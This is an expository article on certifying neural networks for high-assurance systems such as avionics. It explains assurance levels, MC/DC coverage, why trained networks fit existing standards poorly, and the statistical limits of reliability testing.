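# Certifying neural networks for high-assurance systems: dependability, predictability and readiness criteria

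## What certification asks of ordinary software

A high-assurance system is one whose failure could kill, injure or do grave damage. Examples are the flight controls of an airliner, railway signalling, the brakes of a car and the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. The makers of such a system must produce strong evidence that it is safe before anyone uses it, and in most industries another party must formally accept that evidence. This acceptance is called certification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Assurance means both the justified confidence behind that statement and the work that produces this confidence.

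Engineers now want to put neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, into high-assurance systems. Certifiers will judge these networks against decades of practice with ordinary software, which people write to a specification and can read.

### Arguments, evidence and the safety case

Rushby argued in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that all safety certification rests on examining an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. The evidence may concern the product, such as test results and proofs, or how developers built it, such as coding rules and staff qualifications.

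A safety case is the complete written argument that a system is safe. For a cabin-pressure warning, the top claim might be that the pilots will learn of a pressure loss in time to act. Claims about the sensor, the software and the pilots' response would support it, each with its own evidence. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before the authority considers approval (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021).

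Aviation relies mostly on standards instead. A manufacturer meets a list of objectives, but the committee that wrote the list leaves unwritten the argument connecting those objectives to safety. Rushby sees merit in both approaches. Standards draw on a lot of experience, but they change slowly and can fit a new kind of product badly without anyone noticing. A safety case can fit the product exactly, but it can also be done badly. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

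Certification requirements are looser still for cars. No authority certifies individual pieces of equipment, although each new model must conform to national and international norms. Manufacturers adopt the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 voluntarily.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

The cabin pressure alert is an example of how the aviation certification process works. In normal operation, the pressure in an airliner's cabin is equivalent to that at an altitude of 8,000 feet or less. If the pressure drops, the pilots have to know before the thin air impairs them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an alert when the cabin pressure altitude exceeds 10,000 feet, under a rule last revised in its *High Elevation Airport Operations* (2023).

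There is an exception for airports so high that the alert would sound on an aircraft with nothing wrong. For operations there, the manufacturer may raise the threshold to 15,000 feet or to 2,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum takeoff and landing altitude, whichever is greater. On arrival, the threshold may not change until the descent starts. After takeoff, it must return to 10,000 feet before cruise, and the pilots must see an indication whenever it has changed. This exception adds a second threshold, a mode and switching rules to a function that would otherwise take one line.

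Safety engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it and what would happen if it gave misleading information. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for small aeroplanes, gives sample answers. It classifies total loss of the altitude display as hazardous and a display that misleads without warning as catastrophic. The misleading display is more dangerous because a pilot with a blank one at least knows to look elsewhere.

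The cabin alert's dangerous failure is not sounding when the cabin loses pressure. A broken alert harms nobody before then, and nobody may notice that it is broken. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, calls this a latent failure. Manufacturers must remove latent failures that could combine with another fault to cause a hazardous or catastrophic outcome or, where removal is impractical, shorten the time they can persist.

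The same guidance grades outcomes by severity and sets a likelihood for each. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, then matches each class with a level of rigour:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less (reference value only) | D |
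| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flying hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA treats the figures as a supplement to engineering judgement and warns that meeting them may not be enough to show compliance.

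Rushby reconstructs the figure of 10⁻⁹ with simple arithmetic. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure has not changed, although modern fleets have thousands of aircraft that fly more hours and last longer.

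The FAA lists incapacitated pilots among the catastrophic effects, so suppose the assessment puts the alert's software at Level A. A real assessment might well result in a lower level, since the pilots also have a gauge showing cabin altitude.

Other industries grade functions in a similar way. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a band for dangerous failures of a complete safety function, from sensor to actuator. One column applies to functions that act on rare occasions, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to functions in frequent or constant use:

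| Level | Probability of failure each time the function must act (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and grades hazards from ASIL A up to ASIL D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. EN 50128 covers software for railway control and protection, and uses SILs.

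### Requirements, code and tests

Once the software has a level, a set of industry documents governs the work. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761 the safety assessment, and DO-178C the software. Regulators recognise these documents without imposing them. In Europe, under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.)

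Engineers write high-level software requirements from the system requirement, then use those to write low-level requirements precise enough to code from. In a much simplified cabin alert, the programmer might end up with one decision: sound the alert if the cabin is above 10,000 feet and high-airport mode is off, or if the cabin is above 15,000 feet.

Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every line of code back to a requirement. These links expose requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Designers sometimes add behaviour with no parent requirement, such as a filter that ignores readings above the alert threshold until three in a row exceed it. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and it must go back to the safety engineers, because a filter that suppresses noise also delays the warning.

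Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that people who work from the code tend to treat whatever it does as the expected result and cannot find requirements that it leaves out. Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. A gap may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose.

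The coverage a program needs depends on its level. Levels A to C require statement coverage, which means the tests must run every statement at least once. For an "if" statement with no "else" that switches on the cabin alert, one test at 11,000 feet in cruise is enough. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means the decision must come out both true and false. Tests at 11,000 and 8,000 feet in cruise achieve that, but the program would pass both even if its author had forgotten about high airports.

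Level A alone adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Here the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the cabin alert:

| Test | Above 10,000 ft? | High-airport mode | Above 15,000 ft? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ft, cruise | No | Off | No | Silent |
| 11,000 ft, cruise | Yes | Off | No | Sounds |
| 11,000 ft, high airport | Yes | On | No | Silent |
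| 16,000 ft, high airport | Yes | On | Yes | Sounds |

Each row differs from the one above it in exactly one condition, and each time the result flips. In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination of *n* independent inputs takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logic in five airborne units from 1995, in which two expressions had at least 36 conditions. Trying every combination of 36 inputs would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need 37 tests in total.

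A set of tests this small can miss mistakes. If the programmer had typed "exclusive or" instead of "or", the program would pass all four tests, achieve full MC/DC, and stay silent at 16,000 feet in cruise. One more test based on the plain requirement, at that altitude in cruise, would expose the mistake. MC/DC measures how thorough a set of tests is, and a good score does not mean the program is correct. Rushby sees a less obvious use for MC/DC in forcing people to write detailed requirements, since tests written from requirements can reach such coverage only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the branches in the code.

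All of this checks a program against its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. Rushby reads the incident reports as showing that essentially all flight-software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Warnings can also have bad requirements, even when there is no software fault. In 2005 the cabin altitude horn on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 worked as its designers intended, but the pilots mistook it for the takeoff-configuration warning, which used the same sound. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died. A later directive from the US Department of Transportation required separate lights for the two warnings.

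### Rigour without a failure rate

DO-178C grades the rigour of software development and does not guarantee a failure rate. Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C. Tables of the levels often print 10⁻⁹ beside Level A, meaning less than one failure in a billion hours, but that number is the target for the failure condition on the aircraft, and nobody has measured or calculated it for the code.

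Hardware parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure, but a software fault is a design mistake that is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever the triggering input arrives. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors. Testing every state of a complex system is also infeasible. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

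There is a puzzle in this, and Rushby states it clearly: the aircraft-level targets are rates, the software objectives concern correctness, and it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness produces a lower rate. His answer, which builds on earlier work by others, is to ask how probable it is that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. For software that responds to separate demands, a simplified version is:

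P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the probability that the software is imperfect to 1 and test heavily to bring the probability that imperfect software fails below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second probability to 1, so it relies entirely on reducing the first, and meeting more objectives at a higher level should make imperfection less likely. Rushby doubts that the probability of imperfection gets close to 10⁻⁹. Incidents involving software suggest that the overall failure rate might be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft contributes a factor of 10⁻³, Level A would contribute only about 10⁻⁴.

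These are rough estimates for DO-178B, the previous edition. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, and the requirements were again at fault. Such dangerous interactions are also why the FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

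### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a small unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. The most common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 3 and 2 give a total of 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a total of −1.5, so the output is 0.

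Neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as inputs. If *x* is the list of inputs, a network with one hidden layer computes

*y* = W₂ · ReLU(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Without the ReLU step the two layers would collapse into one linear formula. With it, the network becomes a patchwork of linear pieces, and enough pieces can approximate very complicated relationships, such as the one between the pixels of a photograph and the position of a runway. The tables grow quickly: a layer of 1,000 neurons reading 1,000 inputs has a million weights.

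A training program sets those weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer. The program starts from random weights, measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers keep some examples out of training as a test set, because a network can do well on examples it has trained on and badly on new ones.

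Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained network. The chosen design may be unable to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, the training examples are only a sample of the inputs the network will receive, and training may produce weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to networks that finish training before the system enters service, which they consider a reasonable first step towards certification. Such a network runs as an ordinary fixed program, with a long list of constants and a set sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. The same input gives the same output as long as the arithmetic is done in the same order. A programmer could write the few loops it needs, trace them to requirements and test them to Level A. The difficulty is that no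 engineer derived the constants from a requirement.

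## Why a trained network does not fit the existing standards

Developers who train a network skip much of the work that DO-178C requires, because nobody turns requirements into code that a colleague can read. They therefore cannot produce some of the evidence that existing standards require for certification.

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on the problem. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), known as the Statement of Concerns, compares current aerospace standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in the Statement.

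The committee later condensed the gap into three assumptions, in slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The examples in this table compare the cabin pressure alert with a network that finds runways in camera images:

| Assumption behind current certification | Cabin pressure alert | Runway-finding network |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers work from knowledge, such as requirements and models | A rule gives the altitudes at which the alert must sound | Developers supply example images |
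| People design software for other people to understand and audit | A reviewer can read the decision in a minute | A reviewer sees millions of numbers |
| Source code traces to functional requirements | The figure 15,000 comes from a sentence in the requirements | No weight comes from any particular requirement |

SAE International said the committee's purpose was to find out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee therefore assumed that a gap existed. Some certification engineers think that others have exaggerated this gap.

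### The missing specification

The requirement for the cabin alert is complete because it specifies whether the alert should sound for any cabin altitude and high-airport mode setting.

A requirement to "recognise a runway" is easy to write, but a programmer would also need to know which images show one. Even a small greyscale picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) argues that no text or model can define every appearance of a runway across all weather, light and camera errors. Developers instead collect millions of images and hope that these will complete the requirement.

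Engineers often use a network because they cannot write a specification for the task. If they could state the rule for recognising a runway, a programmer could code it and DO-178C would apply.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) compares two ways of detecting other aircraft. A radar emits a pulse and times the echo, so engineers can model each step from known physics and analyse the system from the bottom up. A camera image depends on lighting, weather and background in ways nobody can model in full, so engineers have to train a network on the whole task and then measure how well it does.

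Some networks have a complete specification. Collins Aerospace built a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Testers can run the original algorithm on any input and compare its answer with the network's. The specification problem is worst for perception, where only a person looking at the picture can judge the right answer.

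Developers of a perception network can still write statistical requirements. Gariel and colleagues suggest maximum rates of missed and false detections, both overall and for particular weather, light and distances, along with limits on position error. Testers can check these requirements, but they cannot work out the right answer for a new foggy image from a maximum miss rate in fog. A person must supply that answer as a label. The labelled images therefore serve as the detailed requirement, which omits any conditions that nobody photographed.

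Much of the work then moves to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. Vidot and colleagues identify two tasks, describing the ODD thoroughly enough and showing that the data represent it correctly and sufficiently. Both are hard to review. A reviewer of the cabin alert can ask whether the requirements cover high airports, but a reviewer of the runway network has to ask whether a million images include enough wet runways at dusk with snow along the edges, and nobody has a full list of such combinations. If Rushby is right that flight-software failures have come essentially from bad requirements, a trained network adds uncertainty to what is already the weakest part of ordinary software.

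### Weights that trace to nothing

Traceability works in ordinary code because each piece of the program has its own purpose. Nobody assigns a purpose to an individual weight in a network, and its value depends on the whole training set, the random starting weights and the order of the training steps. An engineer could link every weight to every requirement, and the links would all be true in a sense, but they would be useless for finding which weights to change when a requirement changes or which weights are unnecessary.

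The code that runs the network traces to requirements, but it would run any network of the same shape, including one that fails at its task. Gariel and colleagues consider the weights at least as important as the code, and Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability cannot show that a network implements its requirements completely.

Traceability also helps engineers catch added behaviour, such as the filter that delays the cabin alert. A network can acquire similar behaviour without anyone knowing. If most runways in the training images had dry grass beside them, the network might come to rely partly on the colour of the grass. This would in effect be a derived requirement, but reviewers would have no line of code to question. Vidot and colleagues warn that biased data, wrong labels or poor training can introduce unintended behaviour that the usual activities cannot measure or prevent.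 They suggest that explanation methods, which describe in readable terms why a network produces its outputs, might restore some of the lost confidence.

Gariel and colleagues propose keeping a different kind of trace. If training and operation are both deterministic, the network's output depends only on the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network and the image it receives. Developers can record the first four exactly. With these records, an auditor could rebuild the network or find every version that was trained on a batch of mislabelled images. The records are valuable because they show where the weights came from, but they do not give a reason for any individual weight.

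### Two hypotheses behind testing

Since nobody can test every input, testers have to make assumptions about the inputs they skip. A certification expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) named two such assumptions.

Under the uniformity hypothesis, testers can test one input from a class of similar inputs and assume the result holds for all of them. For example, a test of the cabin alert at 8,000 feet in cruise covers every altitude up to 10,000 feet. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code, which only compares the altitude with two thresholds, so 7,000 and 8,000 feet follow the same path to the same result.

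For the runway network, testers might group images by what people see in them, such as a dry runway in daylight from two miles away. Nothing guarantees that the network will respond the same way to every image in a group. Two photographs taken a second apart may look the same to a pilot but differ in almost every pixel. Gariel and colleagues warn that a network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Bezzecchi and colleagues, by contrast, expect a network to respond consistently to similar inputs. That may well be true of most inputs, but a tester who uses one image to represent thousands needs it to be true of the whole group.

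The competent programmer hypothesis holds that competent programmers avoid errors that look random, so the mistakes that remain in safety-related software should not make it fail in completely unpredictable ways. The mistyped "exclusive or" in the cabin alert is a typical human slip. It causes a failure throughout one region, so any test in that region exposes it.

A training program adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error over the examples, and does not make slips of this kind. The errors that remain can fall anywhere in the input space and may follow no pattern that a person would think to test. Fresz and colleagues conclude that machine learning violates both hypotheses, because testers cannot easily find classes of equivalent inputs and nobody explicitly programmed the decisions.

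This argument rests on one expert's experience, and the interviews did not measure how often either hypothesis fails. Ordinary software sometimes violates them too, since programmers do make the buffer overflows and pointer mistakes that the expert gave as examples of random-looking errors. Developers of ordinary software also rarely write these assumptions down, and the expert thought that documenting them would be a good step towards safer AI. But these developers can usually defend the assumptions by pointing to their code, whereas the developer of a network has nothing comparable.

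### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is meant to reveal what the tests have missed. For a neural network, it can reach 100% after one test.

A small network could be trained to do the job of the cabin alert. It would compute a score from the cabin altitude and the high-airport mode, and a separate unit would sound the alert if the score was positive. Its neurons use tanh, a smooth curve that turns any total into a number between −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU used in the earlier examples. If the programmer computes tanh with a fixed formula, the program consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply the formula, with no "if" statements.

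A single test at 8,000 feet in cruise runs every statement, which gives full statement coverage. The only decisions are the checks for whether each loop has finished, and these come out both ways during the same run, so decision coverage is also full. Each check has only one condition, so the test also achieves full MC/DC and meets the coverage requirement for Level A.

The training could have failed completely without affecting this result. If all the weights are zero and the final bias is −1, the score is −1 for every input and the alert never sounds. The network still passes the test at 8,000 feet, where silence is correct, with the same perfect coverage.

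The other three tests in the cabin alert's MC/DC set would still catch the fault, because they come from the requirement. But the engineers have lost the warning that those three tests were missing. This loss is more serious for a runway network, because the engineers have no complete requirement from which to derive the missing tests.

A network with ReLU neurons does have branches, because each neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero. This helps less than one might expect. Take a chemical tank with two pipes, each of which can fill it or drain it. The network should report how fast the tank is filling, or zero if it is not filling. Suppose that training produces two neurons, one for each pipe, and the network adds their outputs:

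output = ReLU(flow in pipe 1) + ReLU(flow in pipe 2)

| Flow in pipe 1 | Flow in pipe 2 | Neurons switched on | Network's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Both | 5 | 5 |
| −3 | −2 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | First only | 3 | 1 |
| −3 | 2 | Second only | 2 | 0 |

If the program has a separate "if" for each neuron, the first two tests together make each condition both true and false. The network passes both tests, again with full coverage up to Level A, although it is wrong whenever one pipe fills the tank and the other drains it.

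Testers could require a test for every on/off pattern, which would expose this fault. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. At 100 tests a second, 50 neurons could take about 360,000 years to test, and practical image networks have far more than 50.

The true number of patterns may be much lower if a layer has fewer inputs than neurons, because some combinations can never occur. With only two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line across a plane, and *n* lines divide a plane into at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pieces. For 50 neurons, that is at most 1,276 patterns, which testers could manage. But an image network has thousands of inputs, and when a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible.

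Even testing every pattern would not show that the network is correct. Within one pattern the network follows a single linear formula, and one correct answer does not show that the formula is right for all other inputs with that pattern. The patterns also have no known connection to the requirement. Finding an untested pattern among thousands of neurons therefore does not help an engineer decide what kind of runway to photograph, whereas finding an untested branch in the cabin alert might lead the engineer to realise that nobody had tested high airports.

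Delseny and colleagues observe that existing standards may not fully apply to machine learning and, even where they do, may not achieve the aims of certification. For example, a developer can fully meet the coverage requirement and still learn almost nothing about the network.

### The case for a narrower gap

Several certification engineers argue that much of the existing process still works. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* reports on a 2025 panel with Kim Wasson of the air-taxi company Joby, Robert Voros of the automation company Merlin, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and Natasha Neogi of NASA. The panel rejected the claims that all AI is non-deterministic and that certifying aircraft with AI would need "a whole new set of assurance methods". The panellists said that any system can give misleading information, and that engineers already deal with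 this at system level through requirements and assurance. They added that regulations require the crew to understand how a system behaves, which is different from understanding how it works internally.

The committee behind the Statement of Concerns has moved some way towards this position. Its 2025 slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A functional hazard assessment is still necessary, and the existing system-level standards stay in place. Vidot and colleagues also expect the regulations to stay the same for networks that finish training before installation. A rule that a system must perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions makes as much sense for a network as for any other component. They locate the gap in the standards below the regulations, which set out how to show compliance.

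The narrower view is on firm ground when it comes to implementation. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then install it on a small onboard one, which may store numbers with fewer digits or add them in a different order. Both can change the rounding and therefore the output. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to keep such changes within a budget. In the simplest case, the developer finds the trained network's largest error on the test data and the largest difference between the outputs of the trained and installed versions. The installed version's largest error cannot exceed the sum:

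largest installed error ≤ largest trained error + largest difference between versions

If a runway position must be accurate to 3 metres and the trained network is never wrong by more than 2.6 metres on the test images, the installed version may differ from the trained network by up to 0.4 metres. Valot and colleagues derive similar allowable differences for other common measures of error. They applied the method to several industrial networks, and the installed versions could satisfy the same properties even with lower numerical precision or on embedded hardware. Where no difference is allowable, the developer can aim for outputs that match exactly.

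So engineers can verify a network's implementation. But this work shows only that the installed network is a good copy of the trained one. If the trained network mistakes taxiways for runways, an exact copy will too. The 2.6 metres in the example also applies only to the images in the test set.

The same limit applies to calling a deployed model correct or incorrect. Engineers can do this for the cruising-altitude network by comparing it with the original algorithm, but for a runway network they have only labels and permitted error rates. The committee's slides reflect this limit by equating safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

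System-level assessment also remains valid, because it starts from the effects of a failure and does not require anyone to read the network. It can show that a failure would be harmless, or lead designers to add a backup so that less depends on the network. If it still puts the network's software at Level A, it cannot supply the evidence that level requires. The committee's draft standard excludes networks above Level C.

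The size of the gap depends on the assurance level. The FAA has agreed a means of compliance for the Collins cruising-altitude network, which only advises the pilot and is assigned Level D. Structural coverage is not required at that level, so its failure for neural networks does not matter there. It is required from Level C upwards, even though a single test can achieve it for a neural network, and certifiers rely on it most at Levels A and B.

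Cofer's involvement with both sides suggests that they disagree less than they seem to. He sat on the panel that dismissed the need for wholly new methods, and he co-wrote Bezzecchi and colleagues' paper, which reports the conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The two statements are compatible if developers keep the existing process and add evidence where that process no longer works. On the panel, Cofer said that unintended behaviour is the main way in which AI systems are unsafe, and that this is why they need larger sets of validation data.

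A research project for the FAA shows where new evidence is still needed at the highest assurance level, DAL A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Such a system might help to land an aircraft whose pilots are unconscious, as they were on the Helios flight. The project found that existing standards may not be adequate for this system and built a safety argument around three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity.

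Each property is hard to show for a trained network. Intent means that the stated behaviour is complete and is what people want, but nobody can fully state how a runway looks. Correctness means that the product does what its developers stated, but without uniformity or useful coverage, a finite set of tests is weak evidence for the inputs outside it. Innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Engineers find the extras in ordinary software by tracing code back to requirements, but they cannot tell which weights in a trained network are extra.

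## Dependability: showing that failures are rare enough

Engineers who cannot check a network by reading it can still run it many times and count its failures. Before that count can serve as evidence, they must decide which failures matter and how many trials are enough.

### Which errors matter

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability in two ways. The first is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasizes the justification. The second provides a test, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

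They treat reliability (continuity of correct service) and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences) as separate attributes of dependability. A train that brakes every few minutes for obstacles that do not exist may be safe, but it is too unreliable for regular service.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network gets right, so it weights every error equally. Suppose a network receives ten images during an approach and needs to find the runway in only one of them. Two such networks can both be 99% accurate but fail at very different rates. The first misses images independently, so its chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The second finds the runway in every image except when low sun glares off wet tarmac, which happens on one approach in a hundred, and then it misses all ten, so it fails on 1% of approaches.

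Errors can differ as much in their consequences as in their timing. A car's detector that misses 1% of objects has the same accuracy whether those objects are litter or pedestrians.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that a network fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen such a run can ask how large *p* would have to be to make the run a surprise, with a chance of only 5%:

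(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If *p* were any larger, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one failure. The value 3/*n* is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant rate:

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop | 100 units running non-stop |
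|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing can thus support the rates that regulators set for minor and major failure conditions, at some expense, but not the rate for catastrophic ones. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise concludes that prior testing of avionics bounds the rate of unsafe failures, but that the bound is too high.

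These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then retrain the network to fix the fault, every weight may change, so strictly the count restarts at zero.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, but they all come from one flight, in one day's weather, through one lens. A smear on that lens can hide the runway in thousands of images. For many purposes, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of flights than to the number of images.

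### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined several ways to avoid this burden. Their example is a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

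Extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove bugs is not a practical shortcut, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last and so takes longer to find. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

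Faster testing helps some systems a great deal. If the software handles one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time systems such as flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Faster testing is also of limited help with a trained network, because somebody has to keep supplying and labelling new photographs. A computer can run a million photographs overnight, but running them again yields the same answers.

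Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no opinion at all, the chance that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

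A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running without failure for 1,000 more, and about one chance in a thousand of reaching a million. An assessor who will test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that the system will reach a million, essentially has to believe it can do so before the test begins. The argument then depends on where such a strong belief could come from.

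### Adding prior evidence

Before they test a network, developers know how they collected the data and may have proofs that small disturbances do not change certain outputs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to use this knowledge.

In ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor must supply a complete curve showing how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people can defend such a curve, and its shape can introduce unnoticed optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies much less, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is no worse than 10⁻⁵ per demand. The method then uses whichever curve consistent with this statement gives the least favourable answer.

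The simplest case is short enough to work through. An assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value *p*. The least favourable curve puts all the good belief exactly at ε, where a clean run is as unlikely as the belief allows. It puts all the remaining belief just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as possible. After *n* trials without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

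θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Under the 3/*n* rule, an assessor needs 30,000 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the probability of failure per trial is at most 10⁻⁴. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the probability is at most 10⁻⁵, about 8,300 trials are enough. With 50% starting confidence, about 32,700 are needed, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

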